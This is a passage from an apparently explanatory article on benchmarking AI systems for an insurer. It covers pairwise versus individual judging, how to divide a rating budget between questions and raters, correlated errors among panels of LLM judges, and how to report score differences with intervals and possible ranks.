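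Forced choices can even reverse a correct ranking. Suppose System A alone is right on 24% of the questions and System B alone on 14%, and a very good judge picks the right answer in all of these cases. On the other 62%, both answers are right or both are wrong. If the judge has to choose a winner there and prefers B's friendlier style 60% of the time, B wins 51.2% of all comparisons. If the judge can declare ties on those questions instead, A leads by 10 points, which is the true gap. Allowing ties is not always enough, however. In Landesberg's two-answer test, GPT-5 could declare a tie but did so in only 3.9% of pairs.

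Direct comparison also needs more calls. Scoring each answer from the insurer's systems separately takes 1,000 calls for 200 questions. Comparing all ten pairs of systems on the same questions takes 4,000, with each pair judged in both orders to cancel any preference for the first answer.

The insurer can check the new verdicts against labels it already has. If it has labelled A's and E's answers to 100 questions, about 56 will have one good answer and one bad one. A judge that picks the good answer in 28 of those 56 does no better than guessing. If it picks the good answer 45 times, its accuracy is about 80%, with a 95% interval from 68% to 89%. To check verdicts on two good answers that differ in quality, the insurer needs to label which one is better.

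### Dividing a budget between tasks and raters

Human ratings take a lot of time. *Qistas* (2026), a plan for testing the fairness of language models, calls for two people to rate 600 responses from each of twelve systems. That is 14,400 judgments, or 576 hours at 25 judgments an hour. The total would fall to about 360 hours with less repetition, a smaller sample for one class of responses, and two fewer systems.

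With a fixed number of ratings, the insurer can rate more questions once or fewer questions several times. Let s² be the variance between questions and r² the variance between raters on the same question. If K independent raters rate each of N questions, the variance of the average score is:

(s² + r²/K) / N

With a fixed budget of B = N × K ratings, this equals (Ks² + r²)/B, which is smallest when K is 1. For an average score, rating a new question is therefore always better than rating an old one again, as long as new questions cost nothing. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found the same pattern in real ratings, where rating documents once gave more stable rankings than rating half as many twice.

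This seems to contradict a widely reported study by Google Research and the Rochester Institute of Technology. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks systematically ignore how humans disagree, Google study finds* (April 2026) summarises the study as finding that each example needs at least ten raters. The study itself, *Forest vs Tree* by Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), is more specific. The researchers used a simulator fitted to real ratings to generate results for two models, one deliberately worse, and looked for the smallest number of ratings that made the difference significant.

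They used several measures, two of which appear below. Accuracy is how often a model's answer matches the raters' most common answer. Total variation is how far the model's distribution of answers is from the raters'.

| Ratings | Accuracy: total ratings (raters per item) | Total variation: total ratings (raters per item) |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2,500 (1) | 1,000 (120) |
| Chatbot safety | 1,000 (1) | 500 (80) |
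| Offensive language | 2,500 (2) | 1,000 (140) |
| Job tweets, question 1 | 250 (1) | 250 (40) |
| Job tweets, question 3 | 500 (100) | 250 (240) |

One or two raters per item worked best for accuracy on four of the five sets. The advice to use more than ten applies mainly to measuring the range of opinion. *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026) likewise recommends more items for measuring the majority view and more raters for measuring the range of opinion.

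The smallest budgets for total variation also call for caution because they cover so few items. With 240 raters per item, 250 ratings cover about one tweet, and with 120 raters per item, 1,000 ratings cover about eight comments. Samples this small may detect a difference in a simulation, but eight questions can't represent what an insurer's customers ask. Pandita and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested their recommendations on newly collected ratings.

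The policy settles most of the insurer's questions, so disagreement between claims handlers usually means that one of them is wrong. One handler per answer is a sensible default, with a second on a sample to measure how often they disagree. More raters make sense if new questions are expensive. If a question costs c₁ to prepare and each rating costs c₂, the best number of raters is approximately:

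K = √[(c₁/c₂) × (r²/s²)]

If a question costs $90, a rating costs $10, and the variance between raters equals the variance between questions, the insurer should use three raters per question. If a question costs $20 and the variance between raters is half the variance between questions, one rater per question is enough.

This calculation treats raters' errors as independent, but a strict handler is strict every time. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that accounting for such habits raises p-values, so a significant result needs a larger budget. The insurer should at least have the same handler label all five systems' answers to a question. Otherwise, one system could look worse only because a strict handler labeled its answer.

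### What a panel of judges can average out

A panel of LLM judges costs less than a panel of people and can average out the leniency of individual judges. Zhu and colleagues propose rotating the judges so that each scores an equal share of the answers, which costs no more than using a single judge. With five judge calls per MT-Bench question, the top model differed from the full panel's choice in 51% of repetitions with a single judge and 20% with rotation. Rotation improves the ranking because the judges favour different systems, but it can't remove errors that all of them share.

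Shared errors are common. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide how pairs of sentences were logically related, and compared their verdicts with the majority of 100 people. The number of independent votes that a panel is worth depends on the average correlation φ between the judges' errors:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

With k = 9 and φ = 0.39, the panel was worth about 2.2 independent votes. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. The best single judge did about as well as the panel on one set of sentences and better on two others, although finding that judge requires labels. Some of the sentences are ambiguous, so the majority of people may not always be right. But even on sentences where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was worth only 2.7 independent votes.

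Newer and more accurate judges still make correlated errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of answers. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they were worth only about 1.4 independent votes. Adding weaker open models increased the number of independent votes, but the larger panel was no more accurate than these three.

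Treating every vote as independent also makes intervals too narrow. In one test, Hossain and colleagues used ten judges and samples of 100 answer pairs. They found a significant difference in 79% of samples when they counted all 1,000 votes separately, but in only 52% when they counted each pair once. The problem almost disappeared on mathematics questions.

How the insurer combines the votes matters too. Suppose it has five judges that each accept 97% of good answers and 80% of bad ones, and that their errors are independent:

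| Rule | Good answers accepted | Bad answers accepted | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the five votes | 97% | 80% | 0.17 |
| At least three of five accept | Almost 100% | 94% | 0.06 |
| All five accept | 86% | 33% | 0.53 |

A majority vote makes this panel worse, because most judges accept most bad answers. Requiring all five to accept would help a lot if their errors were independent. But if all five make the same errors because none has seen the policy, J stays at 0.17 under every rule. Giving one judge the policy would probably help more than adding four judges that haven't seen it.

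### What to publish

A benchmark should publish the differences between systems with intervals, and ranks only where the data support them. Suppose the insurer repeats its test on 200 questions with the improved evaluator, whose J is 0.87, and the scores come out exactly as expected:

| System | Reported score | Points behind A (95% interval) | Possible ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 79.6% | – | 1–2 |
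| B | 70.9% | 8.7 (0.3 to 17.1) | 1–3 |
| C | 62.2% | 17.4 (8.7 to 26.1) | 2–4 |
| D | 53.5% | 26.1 (17.2 to 35.0) | 3–5 |
| E | 44.8% | 34.8 (25.9 to 43.7) | 4–5 |

The ranks come from unpaired tests of all ten pairs with Holm's correction. The tests separate every pair except neighbours. The interval for B's difference from A just excludes zero, but the difference is no longer significant after the correction. Non-overlapping groups would be misleading here, because A ties with B, and B with C, but A is clearly better than C. Overlapping groups or ranges of ranks avoid this problem.

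Benchmark maintainers should also publish how often the evaluator accepted blank replies, sound controls and answers with one serious fault. They should report the error rates a and f next to each system's score, with intervals and the number of labelled answers. If a panel graded the answers, they should also report how strongly its members' errors were correlated. Publishing the result for every question would let buyers run paired tests themselves.
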